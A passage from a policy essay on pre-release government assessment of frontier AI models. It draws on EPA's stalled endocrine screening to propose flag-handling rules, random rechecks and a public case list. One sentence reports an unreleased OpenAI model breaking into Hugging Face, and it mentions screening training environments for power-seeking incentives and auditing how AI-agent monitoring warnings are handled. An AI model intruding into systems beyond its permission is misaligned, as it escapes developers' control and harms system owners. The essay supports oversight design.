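Just Security replies that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or later stops cooperating. But an office that imposed a strict default before it had enough staff would create a long queue and then face pressure to approve models quickly, as happened with new industrial chemicals. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring government approval before frontier models are released, recommends that governments take several steps before applying such a regime.

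Frequent extensions are an obvious warning sign. A subtler one is a rise in the number of models the office releases from their limits just before a deadline, since the office may be clearing cases to avoid reporting them as late.

### Who may overrule a flag

EPA's scientists could recommend a second-tier study, but only the agency's leaders could order one, so the leaders could stop the second tier by doing nothing. The office should reverse this default, so that a flag automatically starts the second-tier assessment unless a named official cancels it in writing and publishes the reasons.

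Officials need the power to cancel an assessment because some flags are mistakes. A test may have malfunctioned, or a model may have found the answers on the internet. But an official who knows that critics will read every cancellation may let some pointless assessments go ahead, each of which wastes six weeks of a team's time. Publishing the full reasons for a cancellation could also help someone misuse a model, so the official might have to give some details only to an auditor.

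When the office reconsiders flagged models, it should recheck the same share of cleared models by the same method. EPA reconsidered only the 17 chemicals it had flagged for wildlife studies, so the number flagged could only fall.

The office should also send a few randomly chosen cleared models to the second tier every year. Suppose it sends five of the 26 it clears annually. If the specialists find no dangerous ability in those five, up to 45 percent of cleared models could still be dangerous, at 95 percent confidence. After three years and 15 models with the same result, that upper limit would fall to 18 percent. The extra work would bring the total to 19 deep assessments a year, which would require three teams instead of two.

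Developers have a similar problem with their internal screening. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic checks its training environments for features that might encourage its models to seek power. Models score the environments, and people review the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not measured how well this works and that it did not catch every problematic environment in time. People would also need to read a sample of the low-scoring environments to estimate how many problems they are missing.

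The same paper suggests that outside evaluators examine what happens to warnings about AI agents after a monitoring system raises them. They would count how many warnings the developer discards before any reviewer sees them and check whether reviewers act fast enough to prevent harm. METR's pilot covered how much activity the monitors watch and how accurate they are, but not this later stage. An auditor of the hypothetical office could similarly count how many flags on models officials cancel. If officials cancel many flags but never reopen a cleared case, they are probably using their power to reduce the workload.

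### A public list of cases

Since January 2025, EPA has had a public website that tracks its endocrine data call-ins and companies' replies. Years earlier, it published the status of its first test orders, and it still links to that record from *Test Orders Response and Status Tracking*. Those pages did not prevent the second tier from stalling. One likely reason is that they tracked orders and companies' responses, so a Tier 2 study that EPA had recommended but never ordered would not have appeared as overdue.

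The office should therefore open an entry when it flags a model, before anyone decides what to do about it. The entry would show the model version, the rule that triggered the flag, the due date, any limits on sale in the meantime and the date the developer replaced the model. It would stay open until the office completed the assessment or published a reason for not doing one. A registry of all new models would let outsiders check that developers were submitting everything they should.

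Developers would object that such a list reveals their plans for unreleased products. Criminals might also use it to learn which models are worth stealing. The office could identify models by code number until release and withhold the description of the suspected ability, while still publishing the number of open cases and the age of the oldest.

The list is useful only if someone maintains it. EPA committed to regular updates on its highest-priority pesticides, but its table is still dated December 13, 2024. The EPA Office of Inspector General argued in 2021 that good management controls should outlast changes in leadership. A law that required monthly publication would make the list harder for new leaders to abandon.

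### Comparisons with drug approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove new AI models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. The order that Trump signed four weeks later kept the idea of a government examination but ruled out any requirement to pass one.

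A Just Security article supports mandatory review but calls the drug comparison imperfect. A drug has a known formula, whereas a model's behavior depends on further training, how people use it and the other systems it connects to. Many possible harms are still unknown, and experts disagree about how to test for some of the known ones. The article's author works for Mike Posner, who had proposed a similar review, so these concessions carry more weight than they would from an opponent.

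The article makes an exception for cybersecurity, where a model either exploits a real software flaw or does not. This is a good reason to begin a tiered scheme with cyber tests, but the result is clear only when the model succeeds. A failure may mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants often compared AI with drug development. According to the paper, the comparison is a useful reminder to test rigorously and to keep monitoring a product after release. It warns against taking the comparison further, because updates, retraining and changes in a hospital's patients can alter an AI system after its trial. Researchers can still measure such a system's effects, but they have to allow for the possibility that it will change during the study.

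The safest practice for AI evaluators to borrow from drug trials is therefore deciding in advance what a test can show. None of these writers discusses at length how EPA had a usable screening result and did not act on it.

### How AI models differ from chemicals

Because AI models change and chemicals do not, a late result is less useful for AI. The office therefore has less reason to require long confirmatory studies or rely on old evidence, and more reason to set deadlines and record the exact version tested. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it within hours. It cannot do this once people have downloaded a copy, so the office should be stricter about assessing openly downloadable models before release.

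AI developers also control much more of their own testing than pesticide companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the developer with the two-stage rule only 25 percent for letting outsiders vet its test methods, partly because the developer seeks their input only when it considers this appropriate. Published criteria and independent rechecks therefore matter more for AI than they did for pesticides. Testing capacity may matter less, because developers already have staff and computers that can do part of the work.

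The third difference is that AI tests have no settled validation process. This strengthens the case for starting with provisional tests but makes the office's staffing plan less reliable. When evaluators improve a test, the share of flagged models may jump from 35 to 50 percent in a few months, and two teams that were keeping up will fall behind.

Finally, AI could cause some harm much faster than a pesticide, whose hormonal effects may take a generation to appear. A model can attack a computer system within days, which strengthens the argument for imposing limits as soon as the office flags a model. A default that applies only to sales would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because that model was still unreleased. To guard against a similar case, the office would have to run its first-tier cyber tests in a secure environment before a model got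 access to the internet or to the developer's internal systems.
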